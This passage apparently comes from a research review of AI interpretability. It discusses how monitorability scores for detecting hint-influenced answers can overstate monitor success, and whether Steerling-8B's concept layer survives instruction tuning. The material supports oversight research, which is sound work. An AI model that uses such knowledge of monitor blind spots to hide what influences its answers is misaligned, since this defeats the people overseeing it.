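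Apparent progress can also be due to chance. In the same experiments, three training runs with identical rewards differed from one another more than runs with different rewards did. Hase and Potts averaged five runs, but Cheah and colleagues calculated their error margins by resampling test examples, which doesn't capture variation between runs.

Even a good monitorability score can show misleading gains. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time with a hint and 10% of the time without it. The hint then causes at least (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 75% of the wrong answers given with the hint. If a monitor flags 60% of those wrong answers, a standard score is 0.6 / 0.75 = 80%, which is taken as the share of hint-caused answers the monitor detected.

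Fu and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound, because it assumes that the monitor flagged only answers the hint caused. Out of 100 such answers, the monitor might instead have flagged all 25 that would have occurred anyway and only 35 of the other 75, or 47%. The researchers trained models in three ways to describe the influence of hints and similar additions, and both bounds generally improved. But in one test on logic questions, the usual score, based on the upper bound, rose by 12.45 points while the one based on the lower bound fell by 6.22, so a developer who tracked only the usual score would have seen an improvement.

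Developers can reduce these risks by testing for something the reward doesn't cover. Hase and Potts did this with cues against an option, and found a limit that they had not found with new cues of the familiar kind.

### Does a readable design survive further training?

Fine-tuning can't undo the guarantees that come from running a program, deleting the question or limiting serial depth, because they don't depend on what the network has learned. But a concept layer is useful only if its labels fit and the residual stays small, and further training can change both.

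In Steerling-8B, the average rating of how well labels matched the words their concepts promote rose slightly at each training stage, from 3.73 after the main training run to 3.81 after instruction tuning. The concept layer's share of predictions also rose at each stage.

The separation between named and unnamed concepts was less stable. The loss that measures their overlap rose sharply late in the main run. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to hiding too much of the text and relying less on correct concept labels. In the second stage, they hid less text and added a separate penalty for overlap between the named concepts and the residual. The overlap loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, but after instruction tuning it reached 2.863, above its earlier peak of about 2.7. Greater overlap could make edits less reliable, because removing a named concept may leave the same information in an unnamed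 one.

This happened even though Guide Labs worked to preserve the design by labelling the instruction data with Atlas concepts and keeping the main interpretability losses. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where the user's text and the assistant's reply can express quite different concepts. The last stage also left out the special training for steering, and the reported steering scores come from the model before that stage.

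Instruction tuning trained Steerling to imitate example responses, so these results don't show what reinforcement learning would do. Rewarding only right answers would do nothing to keep information in the named concepts, and neither would a customer's fine-tuning without concept labels. Guide Labs could test both cases by training copies of Steerling further without the interpretability losses, then measuring the residual's share, how well the labels fit and how much effect steering has.
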